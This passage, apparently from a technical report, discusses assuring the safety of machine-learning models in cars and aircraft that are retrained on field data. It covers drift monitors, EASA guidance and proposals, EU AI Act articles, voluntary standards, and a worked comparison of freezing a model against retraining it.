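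Picardi and colleagues suggest counting the classifier's own predictions to detect such a change. Like any self-generated signal, this count can repeat the model's errors, because a model that mistakes rocks for bags will leave those rocks out of the rock count. Their other examples depend less on the classifier. A moisture sensor can show that fog has exceeded the tested level. If the car's position shows that it is on a British motorway, a detected 30-mile-an-hour sign is probably a false alarm. Frequent emergency stops or takeovers can also reveal a problem before an accident happens.

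When a monitor is triggered, the developer may retrain the model, or may instead keep the vehicle out of the conditions that caused the problem and narrow the safety case to match. Picardi and colleagues expect people to make this assessment, because it depends on understanding why the monitor exists.

The proposal is an untested concept and covers only retraining away from the vehicle. Its main difficulty is showing which evidence is still valid after an update. A developer might reuse the hazard analysis or the checks on old labels, but retraining even the last few layers can change any of the model's outputs. A change to one part can disrupt behaviour that worked before, as happened with the Waymo release that made cars pass stopped school buses. Tests of the whole system are therefore the riskiest to skip.

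### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes offline from online learning in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02. Offline learning ends when the developer freezes the model before release, while online learning takes place on board. EASA recommends strict version control, so that only "tested and approved models" enter service. A model that learns continuously in the air could not meet that condition, because each new set of parameters would enter service untested.

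Applicants should state requirements for annotating the data (by people or software), tracing each item to its origin, and keeping training and test data independent. They should also show that the data apply to the period in which the system will operate, a requirement that late labels may not meet.

Issue 02 also limits the use of learned components by assurance level. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only outside the most critical levels, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at a low level. The agency describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

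Formal rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and that reinforcement learning will be covered later. The proposal therefore gives applicants no specifications for training a drone with rewards.

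The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published in June 2026, begins to fill this gap. EASA (2026) announced that Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent, and invited comments until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, describes a provision for "shadow operations" that gather experience in service. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that by September comments on the 2025 proposal had closed and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

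According to EASA's conference paper, an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. If this principle applies to automatic labelling, a model that drafts labels for people to verify needs less scrutiny than one whose labels go straight into training. This holds only if annotators actually check the labels rather than approve them because they trust the tool.

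### European law and road vehicles

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in phases. As adopted, it allows high-risk systems to keep learning after sale. Article 15 requires their developers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. One example is a model that labels rocks as bags and then trains on those labels.

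Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the official check before sale, after a substantial modification. It makes an exception for a system that continues to learn if the provider defined the changes in advance and documented them for the first assessment. For example, a provider might specify that a camera model may recalculate its normalisation averages within stated limits. Defining in advance what a robot will learn from future corrections would be much harder.

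Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, including the ability to override or stop the system, and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on its output. EASA similarly argues in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The school-bus case in Austin illustrates this.

These articles do not apply directly to cars and drones, which the Act leaves largely to the laws for each sector. When the EU writes new rules under those laws, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. They include Articles 14 and 15 but not Article 43, so the duty to control feedback loops carries over into those rules more readily than the exception for planned changes.

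Two voluntary standards add detail for road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, covers the quality of datasets throughout their life, and Abbaspour and colleagues follow its approach in their work on dataset safety. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and continued measurement in the field to test whether the safety case's claims still hold. It sets no pass mark for safety, so the developer has to justify how many wrong labels are acceptable.

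| Document | Status | Bearing on online training data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding, but mostly through sector rules for cars and drones | Feedback loops, planned changes, human oversight |
| United Nations rules for automated driving | Approved in 2026, binding where countries adopt them | Assume no learning in the vehicle that changes its driving in real time |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Annotation, traceability, approved versions |
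| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Voluntary standards | Dataset quality, evidence from the field |
| AMLAS and AMLAS-RL | Voluntary methods | Evidence about labels, practice and rewards |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed guidance | Reinforcement learning, advanced automation |

### Whether to freeze the model

Freezing a model means that its test results still apply to the software in the vehicle, investigators can reproduce a failure, and the regulator knows what it approved. Updating a model can also fail to improve it, as in the *ContinualDrive* experiments.

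The argument against a slow approval process is that it can cause harm by keeping a worse model in service while road conditions change. The classifier that began encountering its hazard five times as often became more dangerous without any update.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres a month, and new road layouts raise its serious errors from one to three per million kilometres. A retrained model would bring the rate back to one. If a full reassessment takes six months, the fleet makes 120 extra errors while it waits. A partial reassessment takes one month, which means 20 extra errors, but it may miss a new fault. If a missed fault added five errors per million kilometres for three months, it would cause 150 more errors. The partial reassessment is the better choice unless the chance of missing a fault exceeds two thirds. If the fault were ten times as harmful, that limit would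 fall to about 7%.

The developer can also keep the fleet off the new layouts until the full reassessment is complete. This avoids most of the extra errors but reduces service somewhat. It is the strongest answer to the claim that a frozen model must grow less safe, but it works only if a monitor detects the new hazard. Otherwise, the fleet will keep encountering the hazard while its safety case still looks valid.

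For periodic releases, the two sides disagree mainly about how much to retest and how quickly. On-board learning raises a harder problem, because the safety case has to cover every model that the learning could produce, including those that result from wrong labels. According to Imrie and colleagues, Bragg and Habli argued that traditional assurance, which assumes fixed behaviour, is inadequate for adaptive systems. Bragg and Habli propose continuous monitoring, safe ways to reconfigure the system and a fail-safe state to fall back on. A safety case for on-board learning is plausible if the learning makes only small adjustments within tested limits. It is harder to make for a model that can change all its parameters in response to its own predictions, because the developer would have to rule out the kind of collapse seen in adaptation experiments.
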